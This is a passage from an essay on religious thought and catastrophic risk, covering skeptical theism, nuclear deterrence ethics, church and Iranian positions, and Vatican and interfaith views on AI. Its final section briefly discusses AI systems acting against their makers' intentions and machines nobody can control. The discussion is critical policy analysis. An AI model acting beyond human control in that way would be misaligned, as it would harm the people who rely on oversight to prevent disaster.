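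Thomas thinks the same is true of human beings being alive at such a late date. They could not have found a fatal catastrophe in their past, but they were more likely to get this far if such catastrophes are rare, so their survival suggests that the true rate is lower. The missing histories that the other side relies on suggest that it is higher, and Thomas calculates that the two effects cancel out. He also imagines a Martian who studies the earth's history and would have existed whatever happened on earth. She can clearly learn something from the earth's survival, and Thomas argues that people on earth can learn the same thing.

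The Canadian philosopher John Leslie gave an example that bears more directly on God's intentions. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, because it would have killed him, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose.

Thomas has the better argument, since ignoring survival completely would mean treating the prisoner's escape as no clue at all. But the dispute makes little difference to the case for precaution. The woman in the calculation expects a 0.8 percent risk next year if survival counts as evidence and 0.9 percent if it doesn't. The selection effect is also weaker for real nuclear wars than for extinction, because a war could leave survivors who remember it.

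### Would a catastrophe be for the best?

A believer might also reason that if God permits a catastrophe, he must have a good reason, so perhaps nobody needs to prevent it. This relies on an idea that philosophers developed to answer the problem of evil. The American philosopher William Rowe posed a version of that problem using the example of a fawn that dies slowly after a forest fire. He argued that since nobody can find a reason for God to allow such suffering, there probably isn't one.

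Skeptical theists reply that humans are in no position to know what reasons God might have. They call Rowe's reasoning a "noseeum" inference, according to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, after biting insects too small for campers to see even when the tent is full of them. Stephen Wykstra compares people to a small child who cannot understand why her parents let her suffer. Michael Bergmann argues that people have no good reason to think the goods and evils they know of are representative of all there are.

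Even if God permitted a catastrophe, it might not be for the best. Under the encyclopedia's definition, God may have a reason to permit a random process without having a reason to want any particular result. A God who valued human freedom enough to let people build nuclear weapons might permit a war that was good for nobody.

The larger problem is that ignorance of this kind could leave people unsure whether they should ever prevent harm. Almeida and Oppy (2003), in *Sceptical theism and evidential arguments from evil*, argue that if human limitations defeat Rowe's argument, they also defeat inferences that people rely on in ordinary moral reasoning. Suppose a technician knows that a deadly virus is about to escape from a laboratory. She can see overwhelming reasons to close the door. But if she has no idea whether the goods and evils she knows about are representative of all the goods and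 evils there are, she also has no idea whether closing it would be best overall.

Bergmann and Michael Rea reply that people deciding how to act need to weigh only the goods and evils they know about. The technician knows that the virus will kill people and knows of nothing that would make up for it, so she should close the door. Trakakis and Nagasawa (2004), in *Skeptical theism and moral skepticism*, also deny that skeptical theism leads to an objectionable moral scepticism. Critics answer that known reasons are a sound basis for action only if they are a fair sample of all the reasons, which skeptical theists doubt. The technician might say that unknown benefits and harms probably balance out, but some skeptical theists think people cannot assign any probability here, which would rule out that reply.

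The reply works best if some duties do not depend on the total outcome. A doctor treats a wounded stranger without asking whether the stranger will commit a murder next year. A believer who accepts a duty to protect life can likewise act on it without trying to work out God's reasons. Someone who thinks the right action is always the one with the best consequences will find it much harder to answer Almeida and Oppy.

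### God's hidden reasons and God's promises

Skeptical theism also undermines confidence that God would prevent extinction. If people cannot tell what might justify the death of a fawn, they cannot tell what might justify human extinction either. A skeptical theist who concludes that God could have no reason to allow something so terrible is making the kind of "noseeum" inference she rejects in Rowe, from not seeing a reason to there not being one.

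She could still hold that God prefers human survival, other things being equal. The philosophers Justin McBrayer and Philip Swenson take a similar position on whether God tells the truth. According to The Secular Frontier's *Wielenberg's Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson's response* (2013), they think skeptical theists can say what God would do if nothing else mattered, but not what he will do all things considered. Predicting that humanity will survive requires the second kind of judgment, because other things may matter to God.

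Wielenberg (2010), in *Sceptical theism and divine lies*, argues that appealing to revelation does not remove the need to guess God's intentions. If God may have unknown reasons to permit terrible suffering, he may also have unknown reasons to say something false. *Sceptical theism and divine truths* (2011) replies that this argument is less plausible than the skeptical theists' own argument against Rowe. In the later *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, Wielenberg instead attributes doubt about God's word to the great amount of unexplained evil in the world, together with what he considers the Christian God's record of deceiving people about future events.

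Many believers will answer that God's goodness rules out lying, whatever else he may do. That position is consistent, but anyone who holds it claims to know something important about which reasons could move God, and so has less right to appeal to mystery when something terrible happens. If a believer says before a war that God would surely prevent it, and afterwards that nobody can understand why he didn't, then no evidence can count against her belief, but governments have no reason to rely on it.

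### Archbishop Fisher's remark

In 1958 the British writer Philip Toynbee published a tract arguing that almost anything was better than nuclear destruction and calling for immediate disarmament and peace with the Soviet Union on any terms, including surrender. It appeared in *The Fearful Choice* with several replies, including one by Geoffrey Fisher, the Archbishop of Canterbury. *The Politics of Fear* (1960) quotes Fisher as saying that, for all he knew, it was "within the providence of God" for humanity to destroy itself in a nuclear war. He added that there was no evidence that humanity would last for ever, and plenty of scripture to the contrary.

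Time reported that Fisher thought it never right to settle a policy "simply out of fear of the consequences". He was not, however, recommending nuclear war. In America that October, Christianity Today's *Nuclear Threat and Soviet Russia* (1958) likewise warned that fear of the bomb might lead the West to submit to Soviet tyranny, though it admitted that the survival of humanity was at stake.

Fisher's view of how history would end changed. According to Papers Past, he preached in Auckland in December 1950 that the world would end by an act of God, not by an accident of physical science. By 1958 he thought people might end it themselves. The two statements are compatible if God can carry out his decree through human folly, but the later one gives less assurance. Anderson (2011), in *So farewell, John Bull*, recalls Fisher saying in the 1950s that the worst the bomb could do was to sweep a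 vast number of people at once into "the other, more vital world". Fisher was right that everyone must die, but a murderer could say the same about his victim.

Fisher's remark about providence supports neither side of his argument with Toynbee. If everything that happens lies within God's providence, a British surrender would too. Fisher needed a separate reason to prefer the risk of war, and the one he gave was that fear is a bad guide. But Toynbee did more than express fear, since he had compared two outcomes and judged one far worse.

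Time described the debate over Fisher's remark as bitter, "even among Christians". A Christian writer named Yarnold appealed to God's judgment in a similar way. He argued that people had thermonuclear weapons, were free and continually rejected God's law, so the end was "logically inevitable" unless they repented. A New Zealand critic of the period, whose essay is in the NZETC archive, answered that men like Yarnold had argued the same way at the time of the Black Death and the Lisbon earthquake. The critic approved of individual prayer and repentance but doubted that whole churches would be converted. History supports part of this objection, since people have read many disasters as signs that the final judgment was near, and it has not yet come.

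John Austin Baker, the Bishop of Salisbury, chaired the working party behind *The Church and the Bomb*, a report that the Church of England's General Synod debated in February 1983. In *Theology and Nuclear Weapons*, Baker (1983) calculated that at most 8.5 percent of the words spoken in the debate were about theology or Christian ethics. Many people had written to him that God was in control. Some meant that God would prevent a nuclear war by a miracle, others that such a war would be his will, and others that he would protect Britain if it disarmed. Baker noticed that none of them needed to worry about what the government decided.

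Baker agreed that fear should not distort people's judgment of what is right, but he thought God's care works partly through human decisions. He argued that faith in providence can steady people once they have done their best, but that they need some other way to work out what is best.

### Nuclear war as prophecy

Many American preachers went further than Fisher and said that the Bible foretold nuclear war. In the second letter of Peter, the elements melt in fire, and some readers after Hiroshima thought this sounded like the bomb. Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth*, a 1970 bestseller, interpreted the invasion of Israel in Ezekiel 38 as a Soviet attack. Lindsey also connected a plague in Zechariah 14, which rots people's flesh while they stand, with the effects of a nuclear explosion. In 1983 Jerry Falwell published the booklet *Nuclear War and the Second Coming of Jesus Christ*.

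Most of these preachers did not expect human extinction. They taught that Christ would take true believers up to heaven before the worst began, and would later return to rule the earth for a thousand years. A listener could conclude that the war was unavoidable and that he would not be there to suffer it. Torres quotes the philosopher Jerry Walls on believers who might even greet such disasters with "a certain grim satisfaction". But believers need not draw these conclusions. Those who think Christ may come at any moment still do not know that he will come this century, and a war could kill their neighbours in the meantime.

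The question came up in the 1984 presidential campaign because Ronald Reagan had talked privately about Armageddon, the final battle named in the book of Revelation. In a televised debate that October, he said that nobody knew whether Armageddon was a thousand years away or the day after tomorrow, and that he had never said the country must plan for it. A group of American religious leaders publicly criticised the belief that prophecy made nuclear war inevitable. Billy Graham, the best-known evangelist in the country, expected the Second Coming but also opposed the arms race, and had called in 1979 for the destruction of all nuclear weapons.

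In Britain, Baker disputed the interpretation of the Bible itself. He argued that "the End" in scripture means the end of the whole created universe, and that human "antics with nuclear weapons" could not bring this forward by a microsecond. He also pointed out that in Revelation God and his angels carry out the destruction and the surviving saints take no part in the battle, so the passage cannot justify fighting a nuclear war against evil. Baker then called these chapters an obscene fantasy that no Christian could reconcile with the crucified Jesus. Most of the American preachers would have rejected that, but his point about who does the fighting relies only on the text they accepted.

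If Baker is right that the End means the end of the universe, believers lose some reassurance as well as some excuses. Humanity could die out long before then, so the prophecy would not guarantee that anyone will be alive to see it.

Even someone who had read the prophecies correctly would have no excuse for helping to fulfil them. In Matthew 26, Jesus says he will die as the scriptures foretold, and in the same sentence he condemns the man who will betray him.

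## Nuclear deterrence and duties that hold whatever the outcome

In *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To*, Hanink quotes Winston Churchill's prediction from the 1950s that "safety will be the sturdy child of terror". Nuclear deterrence puts that idea into practice. A state tries to prevent an attack by threatening to respond with nuclear weapons, which could kill millions of people who had no part in the attack. The moral question is whether anyone may threaten a massacre in order to prevent one.

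People who judge actions by their results will ask whether threatening nuclear retaliation prevents an attack. Many religious writers argue instead that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve, and that someone who refuses to do them may leave the results to God. Unlike the belief that God will prevent a nuclear war, this is not a prediction about what will happen.

### The argument from intention

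In 1956 Oxford University gave an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher at the university, opposed the degree. In the pamphlet *Mr Truman's Degree* she argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. She was not a pacifist, and in *War and Murder* (1961) she blamed pacifism for teaching people that all killing is equally wicked. People who believe this, she argued, see no reason to spare anyone once they decide they have to fight.

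Truman used his bombs, but a government that keeps a deterrent hopes never to use it, so the case against deterrence also needs a premise about intention. The Catholic theologian Germain Grisez supplied one in an argument that, as McCormick remarks, unfolds like a syllogism. Grisez later expanded the argument into a book with the lawyer John Finnis and the philosopher Joseph Boyle, Finnis, Boyle and Grisez (1987), *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*. In outline it runs:

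1. It is always wrong to kill innocent people intentionally, whatever good might come of it.
2. It is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do, even reluctantly and on a condition that may never arise.
3. Nuclear deterrence involves a conditional intention to kill innocent people in enemy cities.
4. Nuclear deterrence is therefore wrong, even while it succeeds.

They use "innocent" to mean people who are not fighting and whose work would be the same in peacetime, such as children, farmers and nurses. Peace Magazine's *The Crime of Deterrence* states their conclusion that countries practising deterrence have a moral duty to disarm even if nobody else does.

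The philosopher Michael Walzer accepted that killing the innocent is wrong but allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, when a totalitarian power threatens to destroy a free civilisation. He thought Britain faced such an emergency early in the Second World War, when it began bombing German cities, but that the killers still bear guilt for what they had to do. The reviewer of the 1987 book in The New York Review of Books calls this intellectual suicide, because it makes the same act both wrong and required. But Walzer's view is not obviously absurd, since people do sometimes face choices in which every option wrongs somebody, and they can reasonably feel guilty afterwards.

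Finnis, Boyle and Grisez reject the exception by attacking consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right. They argue that nobody can weigh lives, freedom and justice on a common scale, so the instruction to choose the best overall result makes no sense. The reviewer wrongly infers that if consequentialism is false, some acts must be wrong whatever their consequences. Someone can believe that killing the innocent is wrong in itself and still allow exceptions when the alternative is bad enough. The absolutists need a separate argument that the rule has no exceptions, and they base theirs on the claim that human life is good in itself and never merely a means.

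### Conditional intentions, bluffs and targets

The premise about intention is plausible in ordinary life. A man who resolves to poison his aunt if she changes her will has already done something wrong, even if she never changes it. In 1978 the philosopher Gregory Kavka pointed out that deterrence differs from such cases. The nephew's secret resolve does nothing to stop his aunt from changing her will, whereas a government threatens retaliation to prevent the attack that would prompt it. Kavka concluded that it could be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan also rejects the argument from conditional intention, although he thinks other moral arguments against deterrence are strong.

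Kavka's point shows that the premise needs defending. But the intention is still not harmless, because a state has to train people who will carry out the massacre if the threat fails, by which time the killing can no longer serve the threat's good purpose.

A government might try to avoid intending mass killing by bluffing. Its leaders could threaten retaliation in public and privately decide never to order it. The French Catholic bishops seem to have relied on something like this in November 1983, when they held both that France needed to threaten mass destruction and that carrying out the threat would be a sin. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez answer that people other than the leaders would still have to intend to retaliate. The crew of a missile submarine, for example, cannot know about a private decision in the prime minister's office, so they must intend to fire if the order comes.

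Another way to avoid the objection is to aim only at military targets. William Clark, President Reagan's national security adviser, assured the American Catholic bishops that the United States did not target civilian populations "as such". Finnis, Boyle and Grisez dismissed this as sophistry, because the Western powers also threatened a final retaliation that would destroy Soviet society. Under American guidance published in 2013, which went further, the country would not intentionally target civilians. If that describes the real plans, the premise about intention no longer clearly applies to the United States. Civilian deaths near military targets would then be side effects. The bishops had learned that planners counted sixty such targets in Moscow alone, so the question would be whether anything could justify so many deaths.

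The weapons may also deter simply by existing, since no enemy can be sure what their owner would do. A state that relied on this would need no settled plan to kill anyone. But the absolutists could object that if its officers train to hit cities, the state still has the intention they condemn.

### Leaving the results to God

None of the premises mentions God, but their defenders turn to him when obeying the rule would have terrible consequences. Anscombe ended *War and Murder* by imagining that Christians who were ready to massacre cities would have to tell God they broke his law so that his Church would not fail: "We could not obey your commandments, for we did not believe your promises."

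Her husband, the philosopher Peter Geach, used providence differently in *God and the Soul* (1969). If some acts are forbidden without exception, a person might face a choice in which every option is forbidden. Geach replied that a rational God does not command the impossible, and that if God governs all events, he can ensure that people face such a choice only through their own fault. Geach accepted that this belief changes what a person expects to happen.

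Finnis, Boyle and Grisez put most of their theology in a closing chapter. They hold that human beings are responsible for choosing rightly and God is responsible for the good of the whole, so a person who does evil to secure the future takes on a responsibility that belongs to God.

Of these appeals, Anscombe's depends on a promise, and the promise in the Gospel is that the Church will survive, not that Britain or the human race will stay free. Geach's depends on God arranging events. Only the appeal of Finnis, Boyle and Grisez leaves the outcome entirely open, so a disaster would do the least to undermine it. A Christian who accepted it could see her country fall under tyranny and have no reason to think that God had broken his word.

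An unbeliever can hold the same moral rule. In *War and Massacre* (1972), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave a secular defence of absolute limits on what people may do in war. But he admitted that he could not rule out a moral blind alley, in which a person can do nothing that is not wrong. Geach answers that worry by appealing to providence, but Nagel has no answer to it. The argument still holds without providence if its premises are true, but accepting it demands more of someone who thinks that nobody will put things right afterwards.

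If moral rules exist to help human beings live well, it is also hard to see why people should keep one that would end human life. A believer can answer that God's commands cannot harm people in the end, even if they seem to. Without that belief, a defender of the rule has to argue, as many do, that some ways of treating people are always wrong because of what a person is.

Critics may object that leaving the results to God is presumption, like jumping from the temple and expecting to be caught by angels. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the man who jumps creates the danger himself, whereas the aggressor creates the danger facing a government that refuses to commit murder. That government can also still defend its citizens by other means. The objection has more force if the government disarms carelessly and neglects those means, since the rule about due care applies to governments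 too.

### Would giving up the weapons be more dangerous?

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez argued for disarmament without promising that it would turn out well. They thought that if the West gave up its nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would use its monopoly to extract concessions. At best, Western countries would end up like Finland, which stayed independent but deferred to Moscow, and at worst like Poland or Czechoslovakia. They also denied having claimed that it was better to be "Red than dead".

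Their reviewer also warned that small states, or even criminals, might blackmail a disarmed great power. Angry voters might then elect reckless leaders, who would rebuild the arsenal in a panic. The economist Thomas Schelling later argued that even if every country disarmed, each would race to rebuild first in a crisis, and the winner might be tempted to strike before the others caught up.

The risk of extinction is a narrower matter than the risk of attack. The worst effects of nuclear war, including the darkening of the sky by smoke from burning cities, require a great many explosions, which are more likely when two large arsenals face each other. If one side has disarmed, a war between them would probably involve fewer weapons. The following figures are invented, but they show how the answer can change:

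| Choice | Yearly chance of a full exchange (1 billion deaths) | Yearly chance of a one-sided attack (5 million deaths) | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the deterrent | 0.2 percent | 0 | 2 million |
| Give it up, and other states change nothing | 0.05 percent | 1 percent | 550,000 |
| Give it up, and former allies build their own weapons | 0.3 percent | 1 percent | 3.05 million |

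From the first row to the second, the chance of some nuclear attack rises about fivefold, while expected deaths fall by almost three quarters. In the last row, disarmament makes everything worse. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality, and the answer depends mostly on how other governments would respond. The field's definition of existential risk also includes permanent tyranny, which Western disarmament might have made more likely even while making extinction less likely.

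The reviewer thought the authors had overstated the Soviet threat. The reviewer also called the collapse of Soviet society a real possibility, though not one to count on. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, so a Western country that disarmed in 1987 would have faced it for only four more years, unless Western disarmament had helped the regime last longer, which nobody can know. This supports the absolutists' warning against trusting anyone's estimate of the consequences, but the warning also applies to the estimate they had offered themselves.

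### What the churches advised

Pope John XXIII issued the encyclical *Pacem in Terris* in April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis, and addressed it to all people of good will. He granted that the weapons deterred, but objected that people were living in constant fear, that a chance event might start a war, and that a lasting peace requires trust instead of equal arsenals. He asked governments to reduce their stockpiles together, under inspection, and to ban nuclear weapons. Nearly all of this reasoning can be accepted without believing in God. Two years later the Second Vatican Council condemned any act of war that indiscriminately destroys whole cities, but did not condemn deterrence.

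Bishop Baker's working party, which wrote *The Church and the Bomb* (1982), started from the traditional conditions for a just war. A belligerent must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not do more harm than the cause is worth, and the working party thought nuclear war would break both conditions. It advised Britain to give up its nuclear weapons and stay in NATO, but did not ask the United States to disarm alone. Limiting the proposal to Britain made it much less risky but exposed the working party to the charge of inconsistency, because Britain would still have relied for protection on an American threat that the working party thought immoral to make. The General Synod rejected the proposal and asked instead that no state use nuclear weapons first.

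The American Catholic bishops took the middle position in *The Challenge of Peace*, which they adopted by 238 votes to 9 in May 1983. They ruled out any attack on cities, even in retaliation, and could see no situation that would justify using nuclear weapons first. They still gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". The conditions were:

- Deterrence may serve only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, so plans to fight a long nuclear war or to win one are unacceptable.
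- A state may have enough weapons to deter, but it may not seek superiority.
- Deterrence must be a step towards disarmament, and the government must judge each new weapon by whether it makes disarmament more or less likely.

The bishops followed Pope John Paul II, who had told the United Nations in 1982 that deterrence could still be acceptable as a stage on the way to disarmament. They distinguished moral principles, which bind every Catholic, from their own applications of them, on which Catholics could disagree. Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No*, a hostile review of the 1987 book, recalls that Joseph Bernardin, who chaired the drafting committee, began with one ground rule, that the committee would not support unilateral nuclear disarmament under any circumstances. The bishops therefore rejected the absolutists' conclusion before examining the argument for it.

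The columnist Charles Krauthammer complained that the bishops accepted deterrence but rejected what makes it work. This objection is serious because if a state may never fire at cities and may hardly fire at anything else, an enemy who expects it to obey those limits has little to fear. The bishops could reply that an enemy can never be certain, and that their acceptance was meant to be temporary. The first reply relies on the weapons deterring an enemy merely by existing, and the second weakens with every decade the weapons remain.

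In 1986 the bishops of the United Methodist Church drew a different conclusion in *In Defense of Creation*. They refused to bless deterrence even temporarily, partly because they thought it had become an idol in which nations placed the trust they owe to God. They were also greatly concerned about the danger to the whole created world. Yet they allowed nuclear states to keep their weapons for a limited time while reducing them together, and did not demand that the United States disarm alone. They justified this by reciprocity. In practice, their position was close to that of the Catholic bishops, who had accepted deterrence.

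Pope Francis went further than his predecessors. At the Vatican in November 2017, he mentioned the risk of an accidental explosion and condemned both the threat to use nuclear weapons and "their very possession". In Hiroshima two years later, he called possession immoral. His argument from accidents does not depend on what anyone intends. The argument of Finnis, Boyle and Grisez would not apply to a government that had secretly resolved never to fire, but such a government could still cause a catastrophe by accident.

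Not every church has moved this way. In 2023 Patriarch Kirill of Moscow said that divine providence had led to the creation of Soviet nuclear weapons at Sarov, the site of a famous monastery, and that the weapons had kept Russia free. Truman had similarly thanked God for the American bomb.

### The Holy See in 2026

Pope Leo XIV has kept Francis's position. His encyclical of May 2026, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which also calls for disarming artificial intelligence, describes the belief that security requires nuclear deterrence as widespread but "erroneous". Cusimano Love (2026), in *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical*, sees no difference between his criticism and Francis's. She calls the American bishops' conditional acceptance of deterrence outdated, since a letter from one country's bishops ranks well below an encyclical. She advises the Holy See's mission to the United Nations, so she writes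 as a supporter. Francis's two plainest condemnations of possessing nuclear weapons also rank below an encyclical, because he made them in speeches.

Vatican diplomats use milder words with governments. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference on 29 April 2026, the Holy See (2026) called reliance on deterrence "strategically and morally questionable". Two days later it asked all remaining states to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession as well as use. According to *Holy See expresses ‘deep concern’ over growth in nuclear rhetoric*, from the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales (CBCEW), the Vatican still holds that possessing the weapons is wrong even for deterrence.

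A nuclear power that accepted the invitation would have to disarm whether or not its rivals did. The Holy See also asks for verified steps, arms control and better communication between rivals, which suggests it expects states to move together. The two requests are compatible if a government has a duty to get rid of its weapons but may take the time it needs to do so safely, unless doing so safely means waiting for everyone else.

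On 30 November 2026 Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis told a conference on the nuclear ban treaty that artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems calls into question the rational calculation on which deterrence rests (Catholic Culture, *Vatican diplomat hails importance of Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*). Even if he is wrong about the technology, he could still be right that a threat protects nobody if the other side acts on a false alarm.

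### Ali Khamenei's ruling

Ali Khamenei was Iran's supreme leader from 1989 until American and Israeli strikes killed him in February 2026. In August 2005 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency that he had issued a fatwa, a ruling on Islamic law, against producing, stockpiling or using nuclear weapons. Critics point out that Iran has never published an original text of it.

In April 2010 Khamenei sent a message to a disarmament conference in Tehran declaring it forbidden to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Iran Data Portal's *Review of Khamenei's Fatwa Banning Nuclear Weapons* reproduces an Iranian news agency's account, in which he recalls that Iranians had suffered from chemical weapons. Iran sent the message to the United Nations, as the Islamic Republic of Iran's *Identical letters dated 20 April 2010* (2010) show.

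In *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, Isfahani (2026) argues that Khamenei's ruling covered only the use of weapons of mass destruction and that officials falsely presented it as a ban on the bomb. Isfahani works for an opposition group and wants the West to destroy the Iranian government. He is right that the 2010 message covered only use, but in a February 2012 speech Khamenei also called possessing nuclear weapons a grave sin.

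The ruling bound Iran's institutions less firmly than officials implied, because Khamenei issued it as a fatwa and never as a governmental decree. IranWire's *What Happens to Khamenei’s Nuclear Fatwa After His Death* (2026) explains that a fatwa guides the believers who have chosen to follow a particular jurist. Many Shia scholars hold that nobody may start following a jurist after his death. A decree, by contrast, is an order the jurist gives as head of state, and it stays in force until a later leader changes it.

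Other accounts give the ruling somewhat more weight. The National's *Did Ali Khamenei’s nuclear fatwa die with him* (2026) reports that many scholars believe Khamenei's death did not cancel the ruling but left the final judgment to his successor. ScheerPost's *The Bomb and the Ayatollah* (2026) adds that a public prohibition from the highest jurist made it harder for the state to reverse course, whatever the ruling's formal status.

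His son Mojtaba Khamenei became supreme leader in March, and a letter published in his name that month did not mention the nuclear programme. Trita Parsi, an analyst in Washington, told CNN the same month that "the nuclear fatwa is dead". In the autumn several powerful Iranians began to say so more or less openly:

- On 30 October Mohammad Javad Haj-Aliakbari, who chairs the council that oversees Friday sermons, said that "revising the nuclear doctrine is a national demand".
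- In early November The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons* reported a wider shift among politicians and clerics.
- Later that month a senior general said that Islamic rulings on nuclear weapons could change, according to Goldberg (2026), in *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?*
- In December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Khamenei's fatwa no longer existed, while signalling that diplomacy was still possible, as the Hindi newspaper report Patrika's *अमेरिका-इजरायल पर ईरान का बड़ा आरोप* (2026) recounts.

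These statements may partly be a way of bargaining with Washington, but they still show how a religious ban can depend on the person who announced it. Anscombe's rule against murder still held after she died in 2001, and the Islamic prohibition on killing the innocent still holds after Khamenei, but one jurist's judgment that the prohibition covers building a bomb can lapse.

### Did any of this change policy?

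CNN reports that for years Khamenei resisted pressure inside Iran to build a weapon. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, but they attributed the halt to international pressure. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to the level a bomb requires. Fear of God or fear of an American attack could have led Khamenei to stop just short of the bomb, so his conduct cannot show which reason moved him. The ruling clearly helped diplomacy. President Obama cited it at the United Nations in 2013, shortly before the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement.

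The American bishops worried the White House enough that Clark wrote to them while they were drafting their letter, but the government went on building the weapons they had questioned. The 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles was far more the work of Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan than of the bishops. Individual Catholics did not change much either. In 1981 Bishop Leroy Matthiesen of Amarillo, Texas, asked workers at the nearby plant that assembled American nuclear weapons to consider leaving their jobs, but very few left. In Britain, successive governments replaced the submarines that the Church of England's working party had wanted to scrap.

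The strongest evidence of church influence comes from the Netherlands. In 1977 a peace council founded by the Dutch churches began a campaign to remove nuclear weapons from the country. The campaign helped bring hundreds of thousands of people out to protest, and the Dutch government repeatedly put off accepting American cruise missiles. The government agreed to take them in 1985, but they had not arrived when the 1987 treaty was signed. The campaign therefore delayed the missiles long enough that they were never deployed there. Secular parties and peace groups also took part, so the churches were only partly responsible.

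The Holy See was among the first to ratify the ban treaty in 2017. By December 2026 seventy states had ratified it, but no nuclear power had. Catholic Culture's *Catholic organizations, religious orders sign interfaith appeal against nuclear weapons* describes "Choose Life", an appeal whose seventy signatories told the treaty conference in autumn 2026 that the world had become more dangerous since 2017. The review conference of the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which five nuclear powers belong, closed in May 2026 without an agreed document, according to Pax Christi International's *Growing concerns after the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026).

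### The realist objection

The German sociologist Max Weber described the dispute in a 1919 lecture. Some people follow an ethic of conviction, under which the Christian does right and leaves the results to God. Weber thought a politician needs an ethic of responsibility and must answer for the foreseeable results of his actions. Realists in international politics add that states have no world government to protect them, so they must rely on their own strength. On this view, a bishop who recommends disarmament avoids guilt himself but leaves other people to suffer the consequences.

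Cusimano Love answers that realists who want to keep religion out of international affairs illustrate the culture of exclusion that Leo criticises. That may be true, but it does not show that deterrence is unnecessary. Her argument is stronger when she denies that war is inevitable, since most of the world is at peace most of the time, though a realist can reply that deterrence is one of the reasons for that peace.

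The churches have a better answer in Weber's own terms, which is that a politician responsible for foreseeable results is also responsible for those of deterrence, including a war that begins by mistake. Deterrence also endangers people who never agreed to it. The Catholic writer Mahon, whose essay McCormick recommends above all others, held that authority over nuclear policy belongs to its prospective victims, not to governments. Taken literally, this would give billions of people in countries without nuclear weapons a say, and no existing institution could collect their votes.

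Recent wars have strengthened the realist case. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil in the 1990s in return for security assurances, and Russia later invaded it. Parsi says that opinion in Iran has shifted because two nuclear-armed countries bombed it twice during negotiations, while nobody has bombed North Korea since it acquired nuclear weapons. But both examples are ambiguous. Ukraine never controlled the codes for its warheads, and Iran's enemies attacked it because they believed it was trying to build a bomb. A government that studies Iran's experience could conclude that it needs nuclear weapons, or that trying to get them is the most dangerous thing it could do.

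## What religious leaders have advised about artificial intelligence

Vatican officials first took up the danger that artificial intelligence might pose to human survival as part of their teaching on war. *Antiqua et nova* ("old and new"), a note from the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture, was approved by Pope Francis in January 2025. It repeats his call for a ban on weapons that find and strike targets without human intervention, and says that machines that kill precisely are a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction. It adds that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" in systems that could act in ways that threaten whole regions or humanity itself, and that this danger "demands serious attention".

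The drafters then rank this danger below what people with malicious intentions might do with AI, which they call the "more immediate and pressing concern". They reason that AI, like any tool, extends human power, and that past atrocities show how people abuse power. This is a good argument about misuse, but it doesn't apply to the danger the researchers had described. A system that acts in ways its makers never intended could cause a disaster without anyone's malice, and there are no past examples to learn from. A less immediate danger can also deserve more effort if preparing for it takes a long time.

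*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on artificial intelligence, quotes John Paul II as saying that people could turn the world into a garden or a pile of rubble. Nothing in the passage suggests that God would prevent such destruction, and the note calls for a clear stand against uses of technology that inherently threaten human life. It describes technological progress as part of God's plan for creation, but says people still have to direct it towards the good.

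Their advice about timing is less suited to a catastrophe. They recommend that families, companies and governments respond to a technology as its effects become clearer, because people can't always predict those effects. This is sensible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, since its makers can correct it. But the response comes too late if the first clear effect is a system that nobody can stop.

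*Antiqua et Nova* also warns against idolatry. Some scientists hope to build artificial general intelligence, which would match or surpass human intelligence, and the document raises the fear that people will look to such a machine for the meaning that only God can give. In its view, humanity would then be worshipping itself and would become a slave to its own work. This warning concerns how people regard the machine, so heeding it would not by itself prevent a company from losing control of one.

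### The statement against superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Its introduction lists dangers ranging from unemployment and the loss of freedom to human extinction. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

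Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The religious signers include Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the popes on AI, and two American evangelicals, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Moore wants powerful AI tools for curing diseases to arrive quickly, but he calls it dangerous, immoral and unnecessary to create "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, objects to racing ahead "without clear and morally informed parameters". His objection leaves more room than Moore's for going ahead once those parameters exist.

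Neither condition for lifting the prohibition mentions God. Scientific consensus would answer the objection that people do not know enough to control what they are doing, and public support would answer the objection that a few people are deciding for everyone. Unbelievers can share these two parts of the complaint about "playing God", which helps explain how evangelical pastors, a friar and secular computer scientists could sign the same two-line statement.

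The prohibition puts the burden of proof on developers, much as Compton's rule about igniting the atmosphere did. Compton's physicists could reach an answer by comparing two rates of energy, but nobody has a comparable calculation for a machine more intelligent than its makers. The signers therefore rely on expert agreement, without saying how much is enough. Moore's distinction between tools and superintelligent machines is also hard to apply. Companies build their most useful tools on the same general-purpose systems they are trying to make more capable, so someone would have to decide how capable a system can become before the prohibition applies.

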